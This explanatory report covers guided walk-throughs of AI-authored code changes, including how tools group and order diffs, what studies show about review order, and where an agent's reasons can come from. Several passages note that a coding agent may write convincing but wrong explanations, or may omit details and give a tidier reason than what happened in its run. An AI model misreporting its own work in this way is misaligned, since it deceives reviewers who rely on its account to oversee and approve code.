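# Guided walk-throughs of AI-generated code changes, and whether their explanations are faithful

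## What does a reviewer need to know about a change written by AI?

A guided walk-through explains a code change in an ordered series of stops. Each stop covers particular lines and describes what the author changed there and why. Walk-throughs matter more now that AI systems write code by themselves, because people still have to decide whether to accept code that often nobody on their team wrote. A walk-through is useful only if it is accurate, and a language model can write one that is convincing but wrong.

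Walk-throughs are part of code review, in which developers other than the author read a change before the team adopts it. A developer who wants to change a project's shared code usually opens a pull request, a proposed change that others review before anyone merges it. Its main part is the diff, which lists the lines that the change adds and removes. Reviewers read the diff, comment on individual lines, ask for revisions, and then approve or reject the change.

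The author of a change may now be a coding agent, a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands by itself to complete a task. The agent starts from a person's request and may try one approach, run the project's tests, drop that approach and try another before proposing a change. The full record of the run, including the request, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results, is called the trajectory. Reviewers usually get the diff and a written description, but not the trajectory.

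Suppose a shop's website sometimes charges a customer twice when the connection drops, and a developer asks an agent to fix it. The agent first tries locking the customer's record during each payment, but the tests time out. It then attaches an identifier to every payment so that the server can recognise a repeat and ignore it. The diff touches four files: the checkout page, a database table, the payment server and the tests. A reviewer can work out from the diff what changed, but not why the agent chose identifiers or that it tried locking first. The reviewer also has to consider what could break, since the database already holds old payments with no identifier. The reasons for a choice, including the alternatives the author rejected and the constraints that ruled them out, are called its rationale, and the diff doesn't contain them unless someone has written them in a code comment.

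### Understanding was already the hard part

Reviewers struggled to understand changes long before AI agents wrote any. Bacchelli and Bird studied code review at Microsoft for their 2013 paper, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*. They watched and interviewed 17 developers from 16 product teams, sorted 570 review comments by content, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. People gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing, but only a small proportion of the comments were about defects, and those mostly concerned minor logic errors. Review also had other benefits, such as shared knowledge of the code and better solutions. Bacchelli and Bird concluded that "context and change understanding is the key of any review", whatever the reviewer's aim, and that the tools of the time left most of that need unmet. Microsoft's own tool offered a list of changed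 files, a diff of the file under review, and a text file with the author's description of the change.

That evidence comes from one company and one review tool, but a later Microsoft study of 911 developers had similar findings, according to Houck (2026), *What are code reviews even for?*, an article in a newsletter on developer productivity. Those developers ranked understanding the motivation for a change among their top three difficulties, and only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description of the code they sent for review. So human authors have not reliably written down their reasons. Reviewers could partly make up for this by asking the author, who was a colleague. Bacchelli and Bird cite earlier work by Sutherland and Venolia, also at Microsoft, who found that the substance of review conversations was "the articulation of design rationale".

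### When the author cannot explain

When an agent writes the code, the person who submits the change may have typed only a single sentence and may not know why the code is written the way it is. A reviewer can ask the agent and will get an answer, but that answer may not reflect how the agent made the choice.

Two papers from October 2026 record how reviewers describe the difference between AI-authored and human-authored changes. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, 78.2% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. Each respondent answered matched questions about the two kinds of change. When asked what made AI-authored changes harder to approve, 158 people described them as harder. Of these, 64 mentioned missing project context and 47 mentioned unclear intent and reasons; one wrote that "there's no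 author intent to appeal to". The lack of an accountable author to discuss the code with was also mentioned by 47 people. Because the question assumed that AI-authored changes were harder to approve, these counts are better evidence of what makes them harder than of how common the difficulty is.

The person who wrote the prompt seems to be only a partial substitute for an author. In the survey, 70.9% of respondents said they check non-trivial logic in a human-written change by asking the author for clarification, and 50.0% said they check it in an AI-written change by asking the prompter. The survey also asked what most often makes reviewers decide they have verified a change enough to approve it, and what they do when they cannot verify part of it in time. The table gives the share who chose each main answer.

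| Reviewer's answer | Human-authored change | AI-authored change |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to approve: I can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Enough to approve: tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Enough to approve: an explanation of the change | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| Part unverified: ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Part unverified: approve and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
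| Part unverified: block until someone resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |

For AI-authored changes, respondents put their own reasoning well above tests, and tests well above explanations. The drop for explanations is the weakest of the six results. It was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the wording differed between the two versions (the author's explanation in one, the prompter's explanation or the pull request description in the other). Still, few reviewers accept an explanation as grounds for approval, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

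The 8.8% comes from a question about what suffices for approval, so it doesn't show whether walk-throughs are useful. An explanation can be insufficient for approval and still help a reviewer find the critical cases and reason through them, though the survey did not test whether it does. The survey does suggest that reviewers will be wary. When respondents ranked eight review activities by the time they take, understanding the intent from the description fell from an average rank of 2.98 for human-authored changes to 4.01 for AI-authored ones, while running the code rose from 5.98 to 4.91. A few people complained that AI explanations had left them less certain than before.

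When Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers what a submitter should supply up front, the most popular answer was still a clear statement of intent and constraints, although its share fell from 70.3% to 47.7%. A summary of which parts the AI generated and which a person edited rose from 11.7% to 35.6%, and a statement from someone that they can explain and maintain the change rose from 16.3% to 33.9%.

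The companion paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), asked reviewers which habits they had adopted or dropped since AI-authored pull requests became common. Of the 200 people who gave a substantive answer, 119 (59.5%) described asking for intent, for provenance (what the AI wrote and what a person wrote) or for a clear human owner, and 125 described checking the code more actively. The most common reason for putting off or skipping a review, chosen by 64.9%, was a vague or generic AI-written description.

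The same paper shows that missing reasons matter most for AI refactorings, which rearrange code and are supposed to leave its behaviour unchanged. Respondents imagined a change that had passed its automated checks and rated how likely they were to accept it without further explanation. For a refactoring, 52.3% were likely to accept a human's version and 19.7% an AI's, the widest gap among eight kinds of change. That makes sense, since passing checks can support the claim that behaviour is unchanged but seldom prove it. Rahman and colleagues treat the gap as an upper bound because the AI version of the question put more emphasis on human explanation.

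Both papers start from 261 responses, keep 239, and give identical breakdowns by country and experience, so they should count as one survey. The respondents were volunteers recruited through emails to open-source developers and posts on LinkedIn. They reported what they believe they do, which may differ from their actual behaviour. They also saw the human-authored version of each paired question first, on the same page, which invites contrast. The survey paper cites an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. Labelling the code as human or AI work made no statistically supported difference to their decisions, but more complex code led them to accept more incorrect revisions. If that result holds generally, reviewers are at more risk from failing to understand a change than from who wrote it.

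### More code per reviewer

Reviewers are also getting less time to understand each change. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report figures from their own company in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*. They use "diff" for a whole proposed change, which corresponds to a pull request here. Over one year, the number of significant lines in each change merged by a person grew by 105.9%. The number of changes per developer per month grew by 51%, and Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of that increase to agentic AI. If both rates applied to the same set of changes, the code awaiting review for each developer would have roughly tripled. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of reviews pending.

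Meta responded with RADAR, a system that scores the risk of each change, has a language model read it, and can land the safest ones with no human review. It has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and landed over 331,000. Those changes were reverted a third as often as others, which is reassuring but unsurprising, since RADAR selects for low risk. The paper uses the growth figures to justify RADAR, and they come from one very large company that has invested heavily in agents. Human reviewers are left with the riskier changes, where a shallow reading does the most harm.

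Open-source projects show similar pressure on review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studies GitHub repositories for AI research and development, and reports a median increase of 183% in code submitted by regular contributors between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Pull requests without visible AI use were still reviewed about 80% of the time. The rate for those with visible AI use was typically some eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappears after weighting by contributor. Discussion fell much more. By June 2026, the rate of comments had dropped to 36% of its early-2024 level on pull requests with visible AI use, and to 46% on the rest. Fewer comments need not mean less careful reading, since a developer may now settle questions with the agent before opening the pull request. But developers also used to explain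 their reasons in comments, and later readers can't see what was said in a private session with an agent.

### What counts as a walk-through

The pull request page gives a reviewer little help with any of this. Hannah Potter points out in *Code Tours* that developers mostly get diffs in alphabetical order of file name, perhaps with a few comments. She proposes code tours instead, which she defines as "a guided interleaving of textual explanations with conceptually grouped related code changes". She presents this as a research idea and reports no test of it, but the definition is a good one. The text sits beside the code it explains, the changes are grouped by what they do, whichever files they are in, and "guided" means they have a reading order. In the payment example, alphabetical order would put the checkout page first, where the reviewer would see an identifier with no visible purpose.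 A tour could start at the server, where the identifier prevents the second charge, then go on to the page that creates it and the table that stores it. This report uses "tour" and "walk-through" to mean the same thing.

Several related kinds of text partly serve this purpose. A summary condenses the whole change into a sentence or two ("gives each payment an identifier so that the server ignores repeats") without pointing to specific lines. A pull request description is the text that the submitter or the agent writes at the head of the proposal. It may contain a summary, the purpose of the change, a list of tests and even the full rationale, but readers have to match its sentences to the lines of code themselves, which is much of the work when a change spans many files.

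Bug-finding comments look more like a walk-through because they are also attached to lines of code. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes Spotlight, an AI reviewer that picks out regions of a diff and gives each one a category, a severity (error, warning or information) and a "rationale". This rationale covers why the region is a concern and what to examine, but not why the author wrote the code that way. Spotlight is also designed to be selective, whereas a walk-through has to explain the change as a whole, including the parts that nobody suspects.

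A walk-through also needs more material than a bug-finder does. A bug-finder can work from the diff, and the evaluation of Spotlight excluded every review comment that a reader could not have reached from the diff alone. A walk-through written from the diff alone could describe what the payment code does, but it could not report that the agent had tried locking the customer's record and abandoned that approach when the tests timed out, because none of the four files shows the attempt.

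## How does a system turn a code change into a guided tour?

To build a tour, a system starts with the diff that the reviewer would otherwise read file by file. It cuts the diff into pieces, works out which pieces depend on which, collects related pieces into groups and puts the groups in a reading order. It then writes an explanation for each group and attaches it to particular lines. Existing systems differ most in how they find the links between pieces. Some compute them from the code, while others use a language model to judge which pieces belong together.

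A small invented change can show each step. Suppose the shop from the earlier example has fixed its double charges by making its server recognise and ignore a repeated payment. Resending a payment is now safe, and a developer asks an agent to add retries to the payment client, the part of the website's code that sends payments to the server. The agent makes the client try up to six times. The client waits one second after the first failure and doubles the wait after each further failure, up to a maximum of five seconds. The wait before retry *n* is therefore min(5, 2^(n−1)) seconds, or 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5 seconds for the five retries.

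The change touches six files. In alphabetical order, they are:

1. `checkout/service.py`: The function `pay_order` now asks the customer to come back later if every attempt fails. The agent also corrected a misspelt log message in another function, `refund_order`.
2. `config/settings.py`: Three new settings hold the number of attempts, the first delay and the longest delay.
3. `payments/client.py`: The function `charge` now sends its request through the retry code.
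4. `payments/errors.py`: A new error type, `RetriesExhausted`, means that every attempt failed.
5. `payments/retry.py`: In this new file, `next_delay` calculates each wait, and `with_retries` repeats a request until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.
6. `tests/test_retry.py`: In this new file, one test checks the five waits and another checks that `charge` gives up after six attempts.

### From hunks to stops

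Ordinary diff tools already do the first step, splitting the change into hunks (continuous blocks of changed lines). The retry change has eight: two in `checkout/service.py`, two in `payments/client.py` (one loads the retry code and the other uses it), and one in each of the other files. Hunks depend on where lines sit in a file, which isn't always a good guide to what belongs together. Because `payments/retry.py` is new, the whole file is one hunk, even though its two functions do different jobs and a tour might cover them separately. Conversely, moving a function is a single edit, but the diff shows a deletion in one place and an addition in another.

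Next, the system looks for links between the pieces. The clearest links are calls: `pay_order` calls `charge`, `charge` calls `with_retries`, and `with_retries` calls `next_delay`. Functions can also share a type. Here, `with_retries` raises `RetriesExhausted` and `pay_order` handles it. Both `with_retries` and `next_delay` read the new settings, and each test is linked to the function it tests. A program can find most of these links by parsing the code and looking up each name's definition. It will miss links that aren't explicit in the code, such as the one between a setting and its documentation. A language model may find those, but it may also suggest links that don't exist.

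The system then groups linked pieces. Following every link in the retry change produces only two groups, the corrected log message and everything else. The reviewer can deal with the log message separately, but the larger group is too much for one stop, so the system has to divide it further. There is more than one sensible way to do this. The table below divides the group by the question each part of the code answers.

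To order the stops, the system can explain each piece before the code that depends on it. (If two functions call each other, neither can come first, so they share a stop.)

| Stop | Code it covers | Where those files fall alphabetically |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How long does the client wait? | The new settings, `next_delay` and the test of the waits | 2, 5, 6 |
| 2. When does it give up? | `RetriesExhausted` and `with_retries` | 4, 5 |
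| 3. Where do payments start to use retries? | `charge` and the test that it gives up | 3, 6 |
| 4. What does the customer see? | `pay_order` | 1 |
| Separate: corrected log message | `refund_order` | 1 |

A reviewer who reads the files in alphabetical order begins with `pay_order`, which handles an error that the diff defines three files later, and doesn't learn how a retry works until the fifth file. In the tour, each stop relies only on code that the reviewer has already seen, and tests appear beside the functions they test. But the tour splits up files, so a reviewer who wants to see all of `payments/retry.py` at once has to leave the tour.

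Dependency order can also run the other way, from `pay_order` down to `next_delay`. The reviewer then starts with the purpose of the change and sees each function where other code needs it, but sees some names before their definitions. Existing tools use both directions, so a reviewer can't tell from the term "dependency order" alone which end a tour starts from.

The system then writes the text for each stop. For the first stop, it might write that each failure doubles the wait, from one second up to a limit of five. A reviewer can check that sentence against `next_delay` and the settings, but the reason for the five-second limit has to come from outside the code.

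Finally, the system ties each stop to exact lines. It must record the file, the first and last line, and the version of the code, because line numbers shift when someone edits the change again. A program can then compare the recorded lines with the full diff and end the tour with a list of any changed lines that belong to no stop.

### Groups from the call graph

*CG-Diff* (Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova, 2026) computes its groups from the code. It builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which, that contains only the changed functions. It then finds the entry points, which are changed functions that no other changed function calls, and follows the calls forward from each of them. All the functions it reaches from one entry point form a group. The reviewer sees the entry point first, with the functions it calls nested beneath it in call order.

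In the retry change, `pay_order` is an entry point, and its group runs through `charge` and `with_retries` to `next_delay`. The two tests are also entry points, because no changed function calls them. One test leads to `next_delay` and the other through `charge` to all the retry code, so `next_delay` is in three groups. `refund_order` has no links and forms its own group, so that every changed function appears in the view.

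Calls don't connect every change in a diff, so CG-Diff has further rules. It groups methods of the same class when they would otherwise stand alone. It shows a changed import statement or global variable next to the function that uses it most, which would put the delay settings beside `next_delay`. It shows the largest groups first, which may not be the best order for understanding them. CG-Diff only groups and orders changes and writes no explanations, so tests of it can show how structure affects reviewers without the influence of persuasive text.

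To see how often this method would suit real changes, Gyawali and colleagues collected 9,310 pull requests from 77 popular Python projects, of which 7,490 changed at least one function. For each, they calculated the share of changed functions that had a call link to another changed function. That share is six out of seven in the retry example, but the median in the real pull requests was only 30%, and 39.6% of them reached half or more. Calls alone would therefore leave most functions in a typical change in groups of one, so a system needs other kinds of link or a model's judgement to build a tour.

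One of the researchers also read 15 well-connected pull requests and judged, for each call between changed functions, whether a reviewer had to read the called function to understand the caller. The reviewer had to in 110 of 116 cases, and in 58 of those the two functions were in different files. Listing files alphabetically would often separate such pairs. The sample is small and favours changes with many calls, and one person made all the judgements, so the findings show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

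### Groups from a language model

Three companies have released tools that sort the changes in a pull request into groups. The companies' pages describe what the tools do, but they are also advertising and don't provide independent evidence that reviewers benefit.

The simplest system is Copilot change groups, which entered public preview in October 2025. According to GitHub's *Grouping changes in a pull request with Copilot in public preview*, the feature automatically groups related changes "such as refactors, configuration updates, or test improvements". The announcement doesn't explain how Copilot forms the groups, and it mentions no reading order. Its examples are kinds of change, and grouping by kind can make a code change harder to follow. In the retry change, grouping strictly by kind would put the settings in one group and the tests in another, away from the functions a reader needs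 to understand them.

Devin Review, a tool from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, comes closer to the full procedure. The launch announcement, *Devin Review* (2026), describes how it groups logically connected changes, orders the hunks and explains each one, so that the reviewer can read from top to bottom. The tool also recognises moved and renamed code and shows the move instead of a deletion and an addition. Cognition's current documentation calls this tour the "Guide view". Reviewers can switch to an ungrouped view with the usual file tree, and they can ask questions about the change in a chat beside the diff.

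CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, has published the most detail about how its tours are structured. *Introducing Change Stack* (Kukreja, 2026) describes an interface that first divides a pull request into cohorts, which CodeRabbit defines as small, independent units of related work. Its example is an agent that adds a feature and fixes an unrelated bug in the same pull request. Each cohort contains ordered layers, and each layer covers specific ranges of lines with their own summaries. The tool adds a diagram when it predicts that one will help. In the retry change, the log message would presumably form one cohort and the retries another, with layers much like the stops in the table.

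The tour starts with the code that later layers depend on. *How CodeRabbit Review reads a PR the way its author would explain* (Xu, 2026) gives the order for a feature that needs a database change: the database structure, the logic that depends on it, the code that calls that logic, the front end, and then the tests. CodeRabbit's product documentation, *Change Stack*, instead places tests in the same layer as the code they cover. That seems better for a reviewer, who can compare a function with its test while both are still fresh. If the tests came last, the reviewer would reach the test for `next_delay` only after the checkout page.

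A model chooses the layers, and CodeRabbit warns that they may differ the next time it reviews the change. To limit confusion, each tour is a snapshot of one review of one version of the code. The reviewer reads the snapshot, but any comment or approval applies to the live pull request. If the pull request has changed since the snapshot, the tool marks the snapshot as out of date. Two colleagues with different snapshots open could still mean different code by "layer three".

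The tour may also leave out parts of the change. CodeRabbit's layers and file count omit files that a team's settings exclude from its review. Devin Review shows how many lines generated files gained and lost but doesn't analyse them. These are reasonable ways to save a reviewer's time, but a reviewer who finishes such a tour hasn't necessarily seen the whole pull request.

Xu argues that a layered tour can be worse than a flat diff if the cohorts are wrong or their order doesn't match the logic of the change, because reviewers then have to reconcile the explanation with the code. Xu makes this point to discourage companies from building their own tools, but it applies equally to CodeRabbit's tool.

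A team can also avoid the problem by dividing the work before any code exists. In a tutorial on stacked pull requests, GitHub advises developers to split a feature into layers, each building on the one below, and then have the agent produce a separate pull request for each layer. The reviewer reads the stack from bottom to top. In the retry example, `next_delay` and its settings could form the first pull request and the change to the checkout page the last. The project's history then records the boundaries, so a model doesn't have to infer them from a finished diff. But someone has to know the right layers in advance, which is difficult when an agent finds its solution by trial and error.

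### Three levels of detail

A tour of a large change can be in the right order and still be too detailed for someone who doesn't yet know what the change is for. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, a design study from June 2026, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues asked 17 practitioners what made AI-generated changes to multiple files hard to review. Seven of them later sketched a better tool on paper, and their sketches led to a process with three levels.

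The first level is an overview, where the reviewer can look at a diagram of the affected architecture, a diagram of the data flow, or a generated walk-through of the solution and the reasoning behind it. Another view shows how much text the model processed and produced for each part of the work, which can hint that it neglected one part or overcomplicated another.

At the file level, the tool helps the reviewer decide what to check most closely. It treats a change as riskier if people have rarely changed that file or line before. A second language model marks possible problems with red, yellow and green lights. The participants also wanted a "security cage" that limits what the agent can do in the reviewer's workspace.

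The third level breaks the change into snippets, which the designers call chunks. A chunk is the smallest set of edits that a developer could apply together without breaking the program or its tests. This definition is a firmer basis for grouping edits than a model's sense of similarity. In the retry change, the log message is a chunk of its own. But `pay_order` can't handle `RetriesExhausted` without the file that defines it, and the test that checks whether `charge` gives up needs the retry loop to pass. Most of the change would therefore be one chunk. The definition separates unrelated work well, but it doesn't break related work into pieces small enough to explain one at a time.

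The researchers built a prototype and showed survey respondents a video of it. They discarded 54 of the 97 responses because they appeared to come from language models, which left 43. On a scale from 1 to 5, the snippet level had the highest average rating at 3.91, followed by the file level at 3.69 and the overview, which contains the walk-through, at 3.50. Of the respondents, 63% expected the tool to reduce their reviewing effort. Five wanted to move between the views in any order.

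These answers show that developers like the idea. The respondents never reviewed code with the prototype, and they never saw it make a mistake because its narration was written in advance. About a third had taken part in the earlier workshops.

### Copying the code instead of retyping it

An explanation of code usually quotes some of it. If a language model writes those quotations itself, it may change a number or a name, and the reviewer then reads code that isn't in the project. The programmer Simon Willison offers a simple remedy in *Linear walkthroughs*. He had a coding agent build a presentation app for his Mac, realised he didn't know how it worked, and asked a new session of the agent to explain it.

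The agent wrote the explanation with Showboat, a tool that Willison made for this kind of document. One Showboat command adds commentary, and another runs a shell command and adds both the command and its output. Willison told the agent to show any code with standard commands such as `grep` and `cat`, which search files and print their contents. These commands copied each snippet from the file, so the model only had to choose which lines to show.

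In the retry example, the agent could print the lines that define `next_delay` and then comment on them. If the file sets the limit at five seconds, the snippet will show five. The agent could still write ten in its commentary, but the reviewer would have the real line directly above it. The agent could also pick the wrong lines or omit an important one. Copying therefore keeps only the quotations accurate, but it takes little effort and doesn't depend on the model reproducing the code correctly.

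Willison's document covered all six source files of a small app rather than a diff. The same method would work for a change if the commands printed hunks from a fixed version of the code. He reports that he learned a great deal from the result, but this is one programmer's experience with a project that took about 40 minutes to generate.

### Does the order affect which defects reviewers find?

The best direct evidence that file order matters comes from an experiment in *First Come, First Served* (Fregnan et al., 2022). It gave 106 developers a change with two unrelated defects, one in the first file and one in the last. The developers found the defect in the last file less often and spent less time on that file. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) puts the difference at 64% but describes it inconsistently. In one place, developers are 64% less likely to find the defect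 in the last file. In another, they are 64% more likely to find the one in the first file, which would make them only about 39% less likely to find the one in the last. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain without the original figures, though its direction is clear.

Fregnan and colleagues also analysed pull requests from 138 Java projects. *Not One to Rule Them All* (Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) reports that files near the top received more comments in these pull requests too, even after accounting for the number of lines added to each file.

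A tour doesn't remove this effect, because some code still has to come last. In the retry tour, the last main stop is `pay_order`, the code that determines what customers see when payments fail. If attention fades towards the end of a tour as it does towards the end of a file list, starting with the foundations leaves the most visible behaviour for when the reviewer is least attentive. A tour might reduce the problem by being shorter or by putting risky code first, but the experiment didn't test tours.

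It also didn't test defects that involve more than one file. Suppose the checkout page times out after 15 seconds, but the retry delays add up to 17 seconds. The customer would see a failure before the last attempt began, and a reviewer could notice this only by comparing the checkout code with the settings. Dependency order and grouping should help most with defects like this, but the two defects tested were unrelated and in separate files, so they can't show whether it does.

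Changing the order in which reviewers read the code can also help them find more defects in some parts of it but not others. In an experiment by Spadini and colleagues, summarised by Bouraffa and colleagues, 93 developers carried out more than 150 reviews with different strategies. Those who read the tests first found a larger share of the defects in the tests than other reviewers did, and as large a share of the defects in the production code.

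Olewicki and colleagues ordered files by a model's prediction of how likely each was to need a comment or a revision. With 29 expert reviewers, this order led to 23% more comments than alphabetical order. Reviewers also identified the files that needed attention more accurately. Precision (the share of the files they picked that needed attention) rose by 13%, and recall (the share of the files needing attention that they picked) rose by 8%. These results are encouraging for risk-based ordering, though a reviewer can pick the right file and still miss the defect in it.

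Bagirov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2023 from past code reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a programming tool. Sorting files by the size of their changes would have placed the problematic files nearer the top than alphabetical order did. The study compared rankings of files, so it doesn't show that reviewers would have caught more problems.

### What order do reviewers use and prefer?

Developers have long said that related changes should be close together. Baum and colleagues reached that view in 2017 from records of 292 industry review sessions, interviews with developers, earlier research on how people think, and a survey of 201 reviewers. They turned it into principles for ordering a change, meant to make reviewing more efficient. One is that the order should follow rules the reviewer can understand, because an unexplained order can interrupt the reviewer's train of thought.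 A fixed rule such as "definitions before uses" easily satisfies this principle, but a model that can regroup the same change differently on the next run satisfies it only if the tour explains why each stop follows the one before.

Bouraffa and colleagues examined the order of comments in 23,241 pull requests from 100 Java and Python projects, using one reviewer's comments from the first round of each review. They counted a review as non-alphabetical if the reviewer commented on a file and later on one that came earlier in the alphabet. By this measure, 44.6% of the reviews were non-alphabetical.

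That figure is weak evidence that many reviewers reject alphabetical order, because a reviewer who commented on two files in random order would also break it half the time, and the chance would be higher with more files. The displayed order therefore still seems to influence reviewers considerably. They also stayed closer to it overall as they commented on more files, which suggests that they fall back on it when a change is large and they most need a better order.

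No other single order explained the non-alphabetical reviews. Of these, 20.6% went strictly from the largest change to the smallest, and 17.6% began with the files most similar in meaning to the pull request's title and description. Among those that covered both tests and other code, 29% went through all the tests first. Some of these matches must be coincidences, since most largest-to-smallest reviews involved only a few files.

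Non-alphabetical reviewers commented on an average of 42.1% of the changed files, compared with 39.0% for the others, and they made up a smaller share of approvals (36%) than of all reviews. The difference in files commented on could arise because someone who comments on more files has more opportunities to go back to an earlier one, so it doesn't show that leaving alphabetical order makes reviewers more thorough. Comments also reveal only part of a reviewer's path, because people read many files without commenting on them.

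In Rahman, Codabux and Roy's survey of 1,355 developers, 42.4% said they review files in alphabetical order and 57.6% said they use another approach, such as starting with the most important files. Of those who rated alphabetical order, only 10.2% considered it optimal, 53.9% considered it poor, and the rest were neutral. People who use it rated it about as low as people who don't. Its supporters mostly valued its predictability, which helps reviewers find a file again.

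The survey is weaker evidence about missed bugs than its summary suggests. According to the summary, 63.9% of developers were concerned that the default file order might make them miss bugs. But the survey asked whether file order had ever affected their ability to find bugs, and only about 8% answered yes. Most of the rest of that 63.9% answered "maybe". Developers could hardly know about bugs they never found, so a survey can't settle whether file order makes them miss any.

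The answers are more useful as a guide to what reviewers want. Sorting by dependency was the most popular request, with 489 mentions, followed by grouping by module or purpose, with 452. Links between related files had 427 mentions, and putting the most critical changes first had 405. Only 19 wanted the author to choose the order, and three wanted an AI tool to do it. The low number for AI is probably weak evidence about tours, because the question was about the order itself and a model could produce a dependency order. Reviewers who asked for dependency order also differed on its direction. Some wanted to follow calls down from high-level code, as CG-Diff does, and others wanted to read an interface before the code that relies on it, as CodeRabbit does.

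### Does grouping make a change easier to navigate?

Gyawali and colleagues watched seven developers each review two pull requests, one on GitHub's usual page and one in CG-Diff. Three of the developers were software engineers and four were academic researchers, and none knew either project. They had 25 minutes per review and thought aloud as they worked. Gyawali's team varied which tool each developer used first and which pull request they reviewed in it.

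With CG-Diff, participants got an overview before reading the code in detail. One used the list of groups as a table of contents. Another saw that several database systems each had their own version of the same function, and chose which to inspect. Participants could also click from a function to the places that called it. On GitHub, they relied on file names, scrolling and the browser's search box, and one spent a long time looking for a function before giving up.

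One participant saw the same function in several groups and couldn't tell whether the author had duplicated it or the tool was showing it again. The three appearances of `next_delay` in the retry change could cause the same confusion. Code outside functions was also hard to find, and another participant suspected that some changes were missing from the view. Two participants started from the list of files even though the tool had organised the change differently, perhaps out of habit from years of using GitHub.

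The researchers told participants that they were studying how people made sense of a change, not how many problems they found, so the study has no result for defects. After each review, participants summarised the change and described how they would split it into three commits. They did about equally well on both tasks with either tool.

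## Where can the reasons for a choice come from?

A reviewer who follows the tour of the retry change may still want to know why the agent set the longest delay to five seconds. Suppose the agent set no limit at first. The five delays of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds added up to 31 seconds, and an existing checkout test that allows 20 seconds failed. The agent then added the five-second limit, which cut the total to 17 seconds, and the test passed. A tour could get its reason for the limit in three ways: a model could infer one from the finished diff, the agent could write one when it finishes, or the system could record reasons and events while the agent works.

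### Inferring reasons from the finished change

A model that sees only the diff might write that the limit keeps customers from waiting too long, or that very long delays rarely help a payment succeed. Both reasons fit the code, but neither mentions the failed test. The model can describe what the code does and can often guess its purpose from names, comments and common practice, but it has no record of what else the agent tried.

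Research on generating commit messages, the short notes that developers attach to each saved change, has met the same limit. *Beyond Similarity-Based Generation* (2026) describes a system that writes a "what", which summarises the diff, and a "why" for every commit. The "why" starts as the model's guess at the most plausible intent, because the diff alone doesn't fully reveal the real one. The system refines this guess as it looks for the issue report behind the commit. *CoRaCMG* (2025) sorts another generator's mistakes and attributes some of them to information missing from the diff rather than to the model's reasoning, so a stronger model wouldn't fix them.

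Other documents can supply the missing information if somebody wrote it down. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) traced the reasons for 63 commits from five open-source Java projects. They looked for nine kinds of reason and found seven. Commit messages and pull requests mostly gave the goal of a change, while the need for the change and the alternatives to it appeared more often in issue reports and pull requests. No single type of document covered everything. In one commit to OkHttp, a library for making web requests, the developers stated only that the project was dropping support for a network feature. A code comment and two issue reports explained that a bug in Android could crash programs that used the feature, and one of the reports listed workarounds the developers had considered.

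Sun and colleagues also built Argus, which uses a language model to collect and summarise such sentences. On 50 test commits, it found 93.2% of the relevant sentences, but only 51.4% of the sentences it picked were relevant. The summaries still rated well for accuracy, and 12 Java programmers found them useful. The sample favours well-documented changes because the researchers filtered for commits whose reasons were likely to be on record. The only record of why an agent made a change may be a one-sentence request, which would leave a tool like Argus little to collect.

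### Asking the agent when it finishes

An agent that writes the tour at the end of its run may still have the failed test in its context (the text the model can draw on). It can then report details that the diff doesn't show. It can also omit them, or give a tidier reason in place of what happened. Omissions are more likely after long runs, because models tend to use information less reliably as their context grows.

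Google Antigravity, a platform for coding agents, produces an account of this kind along with several earlier documents, all of which Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE* calls artifacts. Before coding, the agent writes an implementation plan, which outlines the proposed changes and technologies, and a task list, which it follows as it works. It then presents its code as diffs. After coding, it tests the result and writes a walkthrough that summarises how it tested the result, sometimes with a screenshot or browser recording. Users can comment on the artifacts as they would on a shared document, and the agent revises its work in response. In another Google tutorial, an agent builds a conference website, and its walkthrough covers the completed features, technologies, validation results and instructions for use.

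When Google (2025) launched Antigravity, it argued that scrolling through raw tool calls is tedious and that artifacts let people verify an agent's logic "at a glance". Artifacts are quicker to read, but the agent chooses what goes into them. A browser recording is direct evidence that a feature worked once, but the text around it is the agent's account. Neither tutorial mentions rejected alternatives as part of the walkthrough, so an agent could correctly report the retry change's five-second limit and passing tests without explaining why the limit is five seconds.

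The agent writes the plan before coding, so the first version can't include reasons that come from a test failing later. But the timing is useful, because the agent can't have shaped the plan to fit the result. A reviewer can compare the finished code with the plan the user approved, if the system keeps that version when the agent revises the plan.

### Writing decisions down as people make them

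Software teams had this problem long before they had agents, and some of them record the reasons for a design decision around the time they make it. A common form is the architecture decision record. According to *Architecture Decision Record*, a guide on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, Michael Nygard coined the term in 2011. His article *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (Cognitect, 2011) describes a newcomer who finds a puzzling decision in a project. Without knowing the reasons for it, the newcomer can only accept or change it blindly, and either may do harm.

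A decision record is a text file of one or two pages, stored with the code. It states the circumstances that called for a decision, the decision itself, its status and its consequences, including the bad ones. If the team later reverses the decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded. Some formats also list the alternatives. For example, the qhana-plugin-runner project's *Use Markdown Architectural Decision Records* lists five options for the format of its decision records and justifies the chosen one.

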